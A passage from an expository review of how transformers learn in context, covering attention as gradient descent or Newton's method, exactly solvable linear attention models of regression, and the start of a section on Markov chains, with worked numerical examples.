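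The first layer passes its update to the second by changing the data rather than storing w. It subtracts from each output the part that w = 0.52 already explains, so 0.8 becomes 0.28 and 2.2 becomes 1.16. The second layer applies the same operation to the new pairs, which gives 0.1 × (1 × 0.28 + 2 × 1.16) = 0.26, exactly the second gradient step. The slot for the query's answer starts at 0 and becomes −1.56 after the first layer and −2.34 after the second. Flipping the sign gives the prediction. The query and key matrices pick out the input part of each token, the value matrix picks out the output part with a minus sign, and a last matrix multiplies by η/N. Only the examples supply keys and values. A stack of K such layers performs K gradient steps.

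*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a reason attention suits gradient descent. Least squares needs a division, here 5.2 by 5, and gradient descent replaces it with repeated multiplication and addition, which attention can do. Proofs still use the construction as a building block. For example, *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) uses one attention layer as one approximate gradient step.

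### What a single trained layer learns

Hand-written weights show only what the architecture could do. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless tasks with 10 examples, each with an input of 10 numbers, and compared it with one gradient descent step of tuned size. The two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions.

The team compared the trained layer with the gradient step in three further tests. After a simple rescaling, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss as either. When they changed the range of the inputs, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. They also applied the layer 50 times in a row, though it had been trained for a single application. Once they damped the layer and the gradient step by the same factor, the loss fell identically for both. This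 agreement is hard to explain unless the layer performs a gradient step.

Theoretical results gave reason to expect that the trained network runs gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, cite a proof by Mahankali and co-workers that one gradient step is a global minimum of the training loss for a single linear attention layer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training can reach a global minimum under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

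The same paper shows that the trained layer fails when the distribution of inputs changes. In the two-point example, the factor 0.1 stays fixed. If the inputs triple and w does not change, the examples become (3, 2.4) and (6, 6.6), and Σxy rises to 46.8. The first step gives w = 4.68, and the second overshoots to −11.7. Garg and colleagues' much larger network also did badly on rescaled inputs, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

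Larger non-linear transformers perform better on prompts whose input distributions vary, though *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the reasons as unclear. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that performance on shifted inputs also improves when each training prompt has its own input variances, drawn at random between 0 and 2. Perhaps a network trained this way learns to estimate the variances from the prompt.

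### More layers and preconditioning

Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The step has to be short enough for the directions with high variance, which makes it too short for the rest. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear networks with two or five layers beat plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A modified method called GD++ reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. In GD++, each layer updates the outputs as in plain gradient descent but also replaces every input x by (I − γXXᵀ)x, where the columns of X are the inputs and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most.

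In the two-layer network, both layers shared the same weights, and averaging trained and constructed weights worked again. With five layers, each with its own weights, the averaging raised the loss, so the only evidence that this network runs GD++ comes from its predictions. The team suspects that their rescaling was too crude for the deeper network.

Changing the inputs is one way of correcting for uneven variance. Another is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix A:

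w ← w + A Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

In the two-point example, A = 1/5 would reach 1.04 in one step. But a matrix stored in the trained weights can suit only typical prompts. Ahn and co-workers point out in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that training may not find an algorithm even if weights that implement it exist. Fu and colleagues summarise their result as showing that transformers can learn preconditioned gradient descent with a matrix adapted to the data.

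### Looking inside full transformers

The networks discussed so far had linear attention, and most had no feed-forward layers. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied complete transformers. They proved that a few layers can perform a gradient step on one example, or update a ridge regression solution to include one new example. They then trained networks on tasks with 8 coefficients and compared their predictions with those of standard methods.

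A 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares at almost every prompt length, and much less with one gradient step or one pass through the examples. When the outputs were noisy, it was closest to ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty. On noiseless data, the closest algorithm depended on depth. It was a single gradient step for one layer, though the match was not close, ridge regression for 2 to 4 layers, and least squares for 8 or more.

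The ridge result is odd because noiseless data give no reason for a penalty. Two gradient steps on the two-point data give w = 0.78, as does ridge regression with a penalty of 1.67 (5.2/6.67). With a single coefficient, each of these gradient steps matches the ridge solution for some penalty. With several coefficients, the two methods shrink different directions by different amounts, but their results can still look alike. So the shallow networks may have been running an iterative method that had not finished.

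Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results with probes, small networks trained to recover a given quantity from another network's activations. In tasks with 4 coefficients, the sum of yᵢxᵢ became recoverable around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector around layer 12, which is the order in which an algorithm would compute them. As a control, they trained a transformer on prompts that all used the same weight vector, so it had nothing to learn in context. The probes recovered the sums much less well from this transformer.

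Still, a probe can detect information that the network does not use. Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all need the sum of yᵢxᵢ, so detecting it does not favour any one of them over the others. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### The case for Newton's method

Fu and colleagues argue that deep transformers converge too fast for gradient descent. Their alternative is an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX, where the rows of X are now the inputs:

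M ← 2M − MSM, with w = M Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

For the two-point prompt S is 5. Starting from M = 0.1, the value of η/N above, the method gives the following estimates.

| Newton iterations | Gradient steps with the same result | w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.036 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.040 |

Each Newton iteration squares the relative error, while each gradient step here halves it. From this starting point, Newton's method produces the same estimates as gradient descent but skips most of them. Fu and colleagues start from a different M, so the match in their comparison is only approximate. The number of steps per layer could distinguish the two methods, but no test of the final prediction could.

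Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on Garg and colleagues' set-up of 20 coefficients and up to 40 examples. They froze the network and fitted a new output layer on top of each internal layer, which gave a prediction at every depth. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors most resembled the network's. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. After layer 9, the network had practically reached the least-squares answer.

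A repeat of the experiment used inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. The directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for the difference in variance. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had with equal variances. This is strong evidence that the transformer does not take one plain gradient step per layer.

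The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. BFGS, a related method that also estimates curvature, matched the network's layer-by-layer progress just as steadily. Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, one that uses curvature as well as slope. They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. But their construction replaces softmax with a simpler function and performs one iteration per layer, while the trained network advanced by about three per layer, so the trained network must do something other than what the proof describes.

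Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, showed that even linear attention can perform a Newton step for inverting a matrix in two layers. With added feed-forward layers, transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts a probability. These proofs, too, show that suitable weights exist but don't show whether training finds them.

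The two camps are closer than they appear from their titles. Vladymyrov and colleagues later found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. Fu and colleagues cite this as support for their view, but it equally supports the view of von Oswald and colleagues, whose GD++ already corrects for curvature.

### Softmax attention as a gradient step with a kernel

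Most of the gradient-descent results rely on linear attention. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single softmax head did not match a gradient step, but two heads came much closer. The exponential of z is roughly 1 + z when z is small, so the second head can subtract the unwanted 1 and leave a roughly linear term. The trained heads showed this kind of cancellation. Softmax helped when inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens. In that case, the first of two layers copied each output next to its input, and the second performed a gradient step.

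Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, treat softmax as an advantage over linear attention. In their classification task, the program draws 5 class vectors at random on a sphere and labels each of 100 example points xᵢ by the nearest class vector. The network must then predict the label of a new point x. One gradient step from zero gives each class a score proportional to Σ xᵢ·x over the examples with that label, which linear attention can compute.

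A kernel is a function that measures similarity, and kernel gradient descent uses it in place of the dot product. The Gaussian kernel between an example xᵢ and the query x is exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For vectors of length 1, ‖xᵢ − x‖² equals 2 − 2xᵢ·x, so the kernel is a constant times exp(xᵢ·x/σ²), which is the numerator of softmax attention. The denominator sums these terms over all the examples, and dividing by it acts as a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the query.

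Trained single-layer softmax networks mostly followed this formula closely on individual prompts. Dragutinović and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. With a fixed step size and a well-chosen σ, accuracy barely changed, but the predictions were less confident and the loss was higher. With σ fixed at a poor value, the adaptive step size helped little. Some networks instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels.

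The term "gradient descent" may overstate what a single layer does. The layer scores each class in proportion to the share of attention that its examples receive, which is a vote weighted by similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient descent step from zero is the same as kernel smoothing, a classical method that predicts with weighted averages. They argue that the equivalence no longer holds once there is a second layer, which works on what the first left unexplained. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test deeper networks, so their results do not test this argument for softmax attention.

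### How to separate algorithms with the same output

Several methods can give the same answers, so an experimenter has to find conditions in which their answers differ. Uneven input variances distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method because they slow gradient descent far more. Reordering the examples distinguishes methods that use all the examples at once from those that use them one at a time. Fu and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, fitted recent examples better than early ones, as gradient descent on one example at a time does.

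Layer-by-layer predictions are useful but indirect evidence, because a newly fitted output layer may combine information that the network has not yet combined. Editing the activations would be a more direct test. Newton's method carries an estimate of the inverse matrix from layer to layer, and plain gradient descent does not. If an experimenter found that estimate in the activations and replaced it with one from another prompt, they could use Newton's method to calculate exactly how the later layers' answers should change. None of the regression studies described here made such an edit.

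### The dispute over pretrained language models

Dai and colleagues made the much broader claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023) that language models act as implicit optimisers and that learning from a prompt amounts to implicit fine-tuning. Their argument starts from the fact that training a linear layer by gradient descent adds to its weight matrix a sum of terms eᵢxᵢᵀ, one for each training example, where eᵢ is an error signal. For a new input q, this sum contributes Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·q), which has the form of linear attention with keys xᵢ and values eᵢ. Attending to examples in the prompt therefore looks like updating the weights. According to Fu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues also ran experiments on language tasks and concluded that models behave similarly under prompting and fine-tuning.

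Linear attention has the form of a weight update for any values, but it is gradient descent only if those values are the error signals of some loss. The algebra alone therefore does little to show that a trained network runs gradient descent.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the regression studies support only a weaker claim than Dai and colleagues make. Those studies show that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on a given task, often after training on that task alone. Dai and colleagues' claim is about the weights that result from training on ordinary text, and it covers tasks of every kind.

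Some of Shen and colleagues' objections are weaker than others. They calculate that von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99 per cent zeros in the query and key matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, but they find far fewer. However, von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only the product of the two matrices matters. Rotating both in the same way fills them with non-zero numbers and leaves the product unchanged, so counting zeros cannot show whether LLaMA-7B implements the construction. Shen and colleagues also observe that another model, GPT-J, kept its in-context ability over a stretch of training while its weights continued to change. The algorithm could still have been stable, since many sets of weights can compute the same function.

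A stronger argument is based on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues rearranged the same 8 examples in a news classification task, LLaMA-7B's predictions changed considerably, and more than those of models fine-tuned with two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. This sensitivity to order rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent. A rougher resemblance is still possible, because a model that reads from left to right processes the early examples without seeing the later ones.

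Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets, using 1 to 8 examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, and measured how closely the ten most probable next tokens agreed with those from prompting. They agreed less than the tokens from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was also usually more accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with 8 examples and needed 512 to reach 0.69.

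Shen and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the same task with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also mostly disagreed with one another in the token comparison, so low agreement does not prove that a model isn't using some form of gradient descent. The fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes over the examples, far more than the few steps that a network's layers might imitate. And because they could not try every subset of the weights, they could have missed a small internal model of the kind von Oswald and colleagues describe. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis and concede that the universal version they tested may be too strong.

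More recent work tends to narrow the claim. Dragutinović and colleagues say only that transformers "may" learn in this way, and list multi-layer networks and feed-forward layers as open problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as algorithmic but holds that the training distribution shapes the algorithm. On that view, a network trained only on regression prompts would be expected to develop a regression solver, which may be of little use in a network trained on text.

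## An exactly solvable model of in-context regression

A transformer trained on enough regression tasks can solve new ones from the prompt. Finding out by experiment how much data is enough would require training a separate network for every combination of prompt length, number of tasks and number of training sequences. Lu and colleagues instead chose a model they could analyze mathematically, a single layer of linear attention, and derived formulas for its error on both training tasks and new ones.

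### From an attention layer to one matrix

Each column of the prompt matrix Z holds an input of d numbers and its output (0 for the query), so the query, key and value matrices Q, K and V have d + 1 rows and columns. The prediction is a single entry of the layer's output, and it depends only on the last row of V and the first d columns of KᵀQ.

The prediction is a sum of four terms, and Lu and colleagues drop two of them. One contains only inputs, so it carries no information about the weight vector. The other uses only the inputs' component along one fixed direction, which helps little when all directions are alike. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* had justified a similar cut by showing that the weights behind such terms stay at zero during training if they start there.

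The remaining weights fit into one matrix Γ with d rows and d + 1 columns, and the prediction becomes

ŷ = ⟨Γ, H⟩, with H = x [ (d/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ , (1/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢ² ]

Here x is the query, ℓ is the number of examples, and ⟨Γ, H⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the matrices Γ and H.

H depends only on the prompt, so it is known before training. Training then means finding the Γ for which ⟨Γ, H⟩ comes closest to the correct answers over n training sequences, with a penalty λ on large entries. This is ridge regression again, with the entries of Γ as the coefficients and whole training sequences as the examples. Its textbook solution gives the trained weights without gradient descent.

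Each input coordinate has variance 1/d, the weight vector has standard normal coefficients, and the noise has variance ρ. A method that always predicts 0 therefore has an expected error of 1 + ρ. The sum (d/ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ equals the weight vector on average, but each coefficient has a random error with variance (1 + ρ)d/ℓ. Given unlimited training data, the best Γ shrinks this estimate towards zero. If the noise variance is 0.01 and there are twice as many examples as coefficients, the error variance is 0.505 and the shrinkage factor is 1/1.505 = 0.66.

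The formulas then give an error of 0.35, while ridge regression, which adapts to the inputs in each prompt, has an error of about 0.02. Even with 100 examples per coefficient, the layer's error is 0.020, twice that of ridge regression. The theory therefore describes how a layer learns a rough method closely related to a single step of gradient descent, but it does not explain how deeper networks come so close to least squares.

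### Three ratios that stay fixed

The formulas hold in the limit where d goes to infinity. The other quantities have to grow with d, and Lu and colleagues keep three ratios fixed:

| Ratio | Meaning | Value for d = 100 in an example |
|---|---|---|
| α = ℓ/d | examples per prompt, relative to d | α = 10: 1,000 examples |
| κ = k/d | distinct training tasks, relative to d | κ = 0.5: 50 tasks |
| τ = n/d² | training sequences, relative to d² | τ = 2: 20,000 sequences |

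*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains these choices informally. The number of examples in a prompt is proportional to d because they have to determine d unknown coefficients, as in ordinary regression. The number of tasks also grows with d, because estimating how weight vectors vary in d dimensions takes on the order of d tasks. The number of sequences grows with d² because Γ has about d² entries to fit. If the number of sequences grew only in proportion to d, training would determine a vanishing share of the entries, and if it grew like d³, the effects of limited data would disappear from the formulas.

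As d grows with the ratios fixed, random differences between training sets average out, and the error depends only on α, κ, τ, the noise ρ and the penalty λ. Simulations with d = 100 already follow the predicted curves closely.

### Double descent in the number of training sequences

The simplest formula applies when prompts are very long and tasks very numerous (α and κ both go to infinity) and the penalty λ shrinks to zero, which is called the ridgeless limit. The error on new tasks is then

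1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) for τ < 1, and ρτ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1

With noise 0.01, this gives the following values.

| τ (sequences / d²) | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

Always predicting 0 also gives an error of 1.01, so near τ = 1 a layer trained on more data can be no better than one that ignores the prompt. This is double descent, which Garg and colleagues had seen as they added noisy examples to a prompt, but here it occurs as the number of training sequences grows.

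The two terms of the formula for τ < 1 explain the shape. When there are fewer sequences than weights, the data leave a share 1 − τ of Γ undetermined. Adding sequences shrinks this share, but it also leaves less freedom in the fit, which must reproduce every noisy training answer exactly. This amplifies the noise by a factor of 1/(1 − τ), which becomes infinite at τ = 1, where there are as many sequences as weights. Beyond that point, the layer can no longer match every answer, and the noise begins to average out. A positive penalty λ flattens the peak.

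Lu and colleagues do not expect this peak in language models. Their layer fits a fixed dataset as closely as it can, whereas language models usually train on nearly fresh data at every step.

### When longer prompts raise the error

For some combinations of κ, τ and ρ, the error falls to a minimum as prompts get longer, then rises. Training and test prompts have the same length in this model, so they get longer together.

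The error on new tasks grows without limit when κ is at most 1 and also at most τ. The formula suggests why. If there are fewer tasks than dimensions, some directions are orthogonal to every training task. In these directions, the rough estimate of the weight vector contains only random error, which becomes tiny as prompts get longer. The corresponding entries of Γ can become huge in the ridgeless limit because they multiply something tiny on every training prompt. But a new task has a real component in these directions, which the same huge entries also multiply.

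Lu and colleagues call this divergence a peculiarity of the ridgeless limit. Any fixed positive penalty would keep the entries bounded, so the unlimited growth is not a prediction about practical networks. With more tasks than dimensions and τ > 1, the error stays finite and approaches ρ + ρκ/((κ − 1)(τ − 1)) for very long prompts. For noise ρ = 0.01 and τ = 2, this limit is 0.12 at κ = 1.1 and 0.03 at κ = 2.

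### The transition at one task per dimension

Lu and colleagues measure how much a model relies on its training tasks by subtracting its error on those tasks from its error on new ones. This difference is zero for ridge regression because it does not use the training tasks.

As α and τ go to infinity with a fixed ratio between them, the layer's gap approaches

(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1

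where c depends only on that ratio. At low noise the gap is close to 1 − κ, which has a geometric meaning. Fifty random weight vectors in 100 dimensions span half of the directions. On average, half of the squared length of a new weight vector lies outside that span, where training gave the layer no signal, and it misses that half. Once there are as many tasks as dimensions, they span the whole space.

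The corner at κ = 1 is sharp only in this limit. With prompts of finite relative length, the gap declines smoothly, eventually in proportion to 1/κ. The memorising predictor's gap falls far more slowly, because it needs a stored task close to each new one, and the number of tasks required for this grows exponentially with d.

Memorisation is a loose description of the layer's behaviour below κ = 1, because one matrix Γ cannot store a list of tasks and select among them as the memorising predictor does. The layer mainly retains the covariance of the training tasks, which is how strongly they vary in each direction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that, with these evenly spread inputs, a layer with Γ fixed at the identity matrix should do well on very long prompts without any training. Training on too few tasks thus makes the layer worse at new tasks than that untrained alternative.

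They present the transition as a theoretical account of the one Raventós and colleagues found. In both cases the threshold grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but Raventós and colleagues' large network needed about 2,000 tasks per coefficient, while the linear layer needs one. A deep network can probably store individual tasks well enough to benefit from them even when there are far more tasks than it takes to span the space. If so, the linear theory explains why the threshold grows with dimension but leaves out most of what determines its size.

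### Tests on full transformers and gaps in the derivation

The simplified layer differs from a transformer in many ways, so Lu and colleagues also trained fuller networks on the same data, with d = 20, 40 and 80. These included linear attention with all its weights restored, softmax attention alone, and two or three blocks of softmax attention with feed-forward layers. All showed double descent. To see how the peak moves with d, they found the number of training sequences at which each network could no longer fit its data exactly, and fitted a power of d to that number. The theory predicts an exponent of 2.

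| Network | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, all weights | 1.87 |
| Softmax attention only | 1.66 |
| Two blocks with feed-forward layers | 2.13 |
| Three blocks with feed-forward layers | 2.08 |

The full transformers match the prediction well, but the softmax-only network matches it only roughly. In a network with two blocks, the gap between new and old tasks also closed at about the same κ for all three values of d. It approached zero somewhat below κ = 1, which may mean that the fuller network needs fewer tasks than the linear layer. These tests support how the quantities are predicted to scale with d, but the formulas for the error apply only to the simplified layer.

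Even for that layer, the derivation is not a complete proof. The error depends on the inverse of a random matrix with about d² rows, built from the H matrices of all the training sequences. Lu and colleagues replace it with a much simpler matrix that depends only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. They make several approximations to do this, such as replacing a random quantity with its average for a given task, or ignoring the effect of leaving out one sequence. They argue that the resulting errors vanish as d grows and set out what a rigorous proof would have to show. They also draw the weight vectors from a sphere instead of a normal distribution, which made no visible difference in simulations with d above about 80. The close match with simulations makes a serious mistake unlikely, at least for the settings they tried.

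### Training tasks that differ from test tasks

So far, training and test tasks have both varied equally in all directions, apart from chance variation in the training tasks. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) let the two distributions differ. They keep the same layer but draw training tasks with covariance C_train and test tasks with covariance C_test, where both covariances are arbitrary. The error formula then has two parts. The first depends on the test tasks only through their overall size. The second measures the misalignment between training and test tasks. It is the average of the diagonal entries of the product of C_test and a matrix calculated from C_train, the noise and the three ratios.

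A simpler measure, which they use to build intuition, multiplies C_test by the inverse of C_train. It is large, and the test tasks are hard, when the test tasks vary mostly in directions where the training tasks varied little. Suppose training tasks have variance 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If all their variance, 2 in total, lies in the strong direction, the measure is ½ × 2/1.5 = 0.67, and if it all lies in the weak direction, the measure is ½ × 2/0.5 = 2.

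As a result, the effect of training on more tasks depends on which tasks the layer is tested on. In simulations with 120 dimensions, the variance of the training tasks fell evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest, and each test used tasks from a single direction. More training tasks steadily lowered the error when training and test tasks were well aligned. When they were poorly aligned, the error could go up and down as tasks were added, or rise throughout. The shrinkage in Γ probably explains this. With more training tasks, the layer learns more accurately how little a weak direction matters, and so suppresses that direction more.

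Letey and colleagues also find that the best training distribution sometimes differs from the test distribution. They report that the misalignment measure also predicts the error of non-linear transformers trained on linear regression. Goddard and colleagues studied a similar question in their experiments with caps on a sphere, but found only an empirical boundary. Letey and colleagues' formula gives the error for any pair of covariances, though only for tasks centred on zero.

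### Examples that resemble their neighbours

The examples in a prompt have so far been independent, but neighbouring parts of a text or recording are usually related. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeat the analysis with correlated inputs within each prompt. The correlation between positions a and b is the entry K_ab of a matrix K, which is unrelated to the key matrix. In the simplest case, K has ones on its diagonal.

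If the query is independent of the examples, a correlated prompt works like a shorter prompt with independent examples. Its effective length is

ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

where k₂ is the sum of the squares of all entries of K, divided by ℓ. For independent examples k₂ = 1, so nothing changes. In the experiments, correlation decayed exponentially with distance, as exp(−|a − b|/ξ), and k₂ is then close to ξ. With ξ = 5 and noise 0.01, 1,000 examples are worth about 200 independent ones. In ordinary regression with correlated data, the error usually depends on much more detail about the correlations than one number.

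The error falls instead when the query is also correlated with the examples before it, because a query that resembles recent inputs tends to have a similar answer. This improvement was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention. Softmax can put most of its weight on the examples most similar to the query, while the linear layer has only sums over the whole prompt. Linear attention may therefore be a poor stand-in for softmax in the respect that matters most on natural sequences, which is using the query's similarity to earlier examples. The theory does not yet predict how large the softmax advantage should be.

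The formulas also require the range of correlations to be short compared with the prompt. If that range grows with prompt length, the number of independent examples no longer grows in proportion to prompt length, and simulations no longer match the theory.

### Low-rank and single-index tasks

*Learning linear regression with low-rank tasks in-context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies tasks whose weight vectors all lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions. The shrinkage formula shows how this structure can reduce error. In the earlier example with noise 0.01, two examples per coefficient and unlimited training data, the layer's error drops from 0.35 to 0.12 if the weight vectors keep the same average length but occupy only a quarter of the directions. The error drops because the layer can discard the random error in the other three quarters. But the layer also ignores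 any part of a new task that lies outside the subspace.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) extends the linear theory to curved functions. In its tasks, the output depends on the input only through one direction a, as y = g(a·x/√d) plus noise. The direction changes from task to task but the curve g stays the same, so a network can learn g during training and needs to find only a from the prompt.

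They compare two places to put the non-linearity. The kernel learner first expands each input into a fixed set of D polynomial features and then applies linear attention. The feature learner applies linear attention to the original inputs and passes the result through a curve learned in a second stage of training. They predict both learners' errors using the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials for averaging over random data. The method is well established but not rigorous, so they check its predictions against trained models. They also prove the results on prompt length for the case of unlimited training data and tasks.

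The feature learner needs a number of examples proportional to d to recover every part of g. The kernel learner recovers the linear part with that many, but needs on the order of d² examples for the quadratic part, d³ for the cubic part, and so on. In the test function, the linear part accounts for three quarters of the variance and the quadratic part for one quarter. With 10 examples per dimension and no noise, as d goes to infinity, the formulas give errors of 0.14 for the feature learner and 0.34 for the kernel learner. The quadratic part, which the kernel learner misses completely, accounts for 0.25 of the 0.34.

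Training data matter in a similar way, because the kernel learner's attention matrix has D² entries and the feature learner's has d². One experiment used d = 32, D = 559, prompts of 1,024 examples and a training pool of only 24 tasks, fewer than one per dimension.

| Training prompts | Learner | Error on old tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
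| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

Both learners show double descent, with peaks near d² (about 1,000 prompts) and D² (about 312,000). Past its own peak, the kernel learner does better than the other learner on old tasks, where its extra weights help, but still does much worse on new ones.

The feature learner's learned curve suits the prompt length used in training, so longer prompts at test time can increase its error, while they always reduce the kernel learner's error. The comparison depends on g having a linear part. The theory does not cover the case without one, where the attention layer would initially get no information about the direction a.

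### Weights as spins

In *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, Li, Bai and Huang (2025) treat the training of a linear attention layer as a spin glass problem. A spin glass is a physics model of many small magnets, or spins, with fixed random couplings between pairs. Some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point in opposite ways. Here the layer's weights are the spins, which can take any real value, and the training loss is the energy.

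The translation comes from expanding the squared error. The prediction for a prompt is a sum Σ sᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ are the weights and sᵢ are numbers computed from the prompt. Its squared error contains products θᵢθⱼ, and their coefficients, averaged over all training prompts, are the couplings. The terms with a single θᵢ act like an external magnetic field, and the penalty on large weights limits the size of the spins. Because the couplings come from products of random data, extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution.

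The couplings have no simple formula, so Li and colleagues use message passing, an iterative method that updates the mean and variance of each spin from those of the others. The method operates on one particular training set with a finite number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions and 100 examples per prompt, ordinary training on 1,000 prompts gave a weight matrix close to the identity, which solves every linear task when prompts are long. Training on 10 prompts did not produce this structure. Message passing also found the structure when given enough prompts. As the number of prompts grew, the weights approached the identity without a sharp threshold.

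In the equations of Li and colleagues, the loss is a sum of squares of linear functions of the weights, so it is convex and cannot have separate local minima. With few prompts, it has flat directions along which the weights can change without affecting the fit. Li and colleagues count these directions and find fewer of them as the number of prompts grows. Yet they attribute the failure with few prompts to training getting stuck in one of many local minima, which contradicts their own equations. Their picture of these minima comes from projecting 1,000 random points onto a plane and interpolating between them, which can produce spurious minima.

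### Solvable training dynamics

The results so far describe the layer after training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026), by two of the spin-glass paper's co-authors, calculates how the layer changes throughout training. The model merges the key and query matrices into one, keeps the value matrix fixed, and has finite numbers of dimensions, examples and prompts. The loss is again a sum of squares, so gradient descent with very small steps has an exact solution. In suitable coordinates, each combination of weights approaches its final value independently. The distance left to cover shrinks like exp(−Λt), where Λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction and t is training time. A direction with curvature 1 covers 63 per cent of the distance by t = 1, while one with curvature 0.01 takes until t = 100 to cover the same share.

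With 10 dimensions and 100 examples per prompt, training on 10 prompts reduced the training loss almost to zero while the error on new prompts rose. With 100 training prompts, both fell steadily. The curvatures also help to explain the double-descent peak. In D dimensions, a slightly reduced model has D² weights. If the number of training prompts P is smaller than D², then D² − P directions have no curvature, so the data do not constrain the weights along them. At P = D² these flat directions disappear, but the smallest curvature is only about 10⁻⁷, so noise can push the weights a long way in that direction, and the gap between test and training error peaks.

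Every prompt in this model has its own task, so Bai and Huang cannot vary the number of tasks separately from the number of prompts, as Lu and colleagues do with κ and τ. Bai and Huang use "memorisation" to mean fitting particular prompts, which a network could do even if no task ever occurred twice. They also say the change they see is not strictly a phase transition, since all sizes are finite.

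*Training dynamics of in-context learning in linear attention* (Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe, 2025) analyses training on the loss averaged over unlimited prompts. Bai and Huang's finite-data solution shows what limited data add, but because it merges the weight matrices, it cannot reproduce a well-known feature of real training, the long flat period followed by a sharp drop in loss that Garg and colleagues' transformers showed. In the merged model, the difference between the training loss and its final value is a sum of decaying exponentials, so the loss always falls fastest at the start. A model of the delay would need at least some weights that multiply one another, as a transformer's separate key and query matrices do. Li and colleagues note that training these two matrices separately changes the dynamics.

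## Markov chains and the learning of sequence statistics

A regression prompt separates inputs from outputs, but in text each word is both an output to predict from the words before it and an input for predicting the words after it. Markov chains are the simplest artificial data with this property. A Markov chain generates a sequence of symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. For a chain with three symbols, A, B and C, these probabilities form a transition matrix with nine entries.

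### Counting transitions

Suppose the prompt is A B A C A B B A. Before the final A, the letter A occurs three times, followed by B, C and B. The raw frequencies give probabilities of 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A. But three observations are too few to rule out that A can follow A.

The Bayes-optimal predictor corrects for this with a prior. Experimenters usually draw each row of the transition matrix from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the probability among the symbols equally likely. Bayes' rule then amounts to adding one imaginary observation, or pseudo-count, of each transition:

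P(next symbol is j, given that the current one is i) = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

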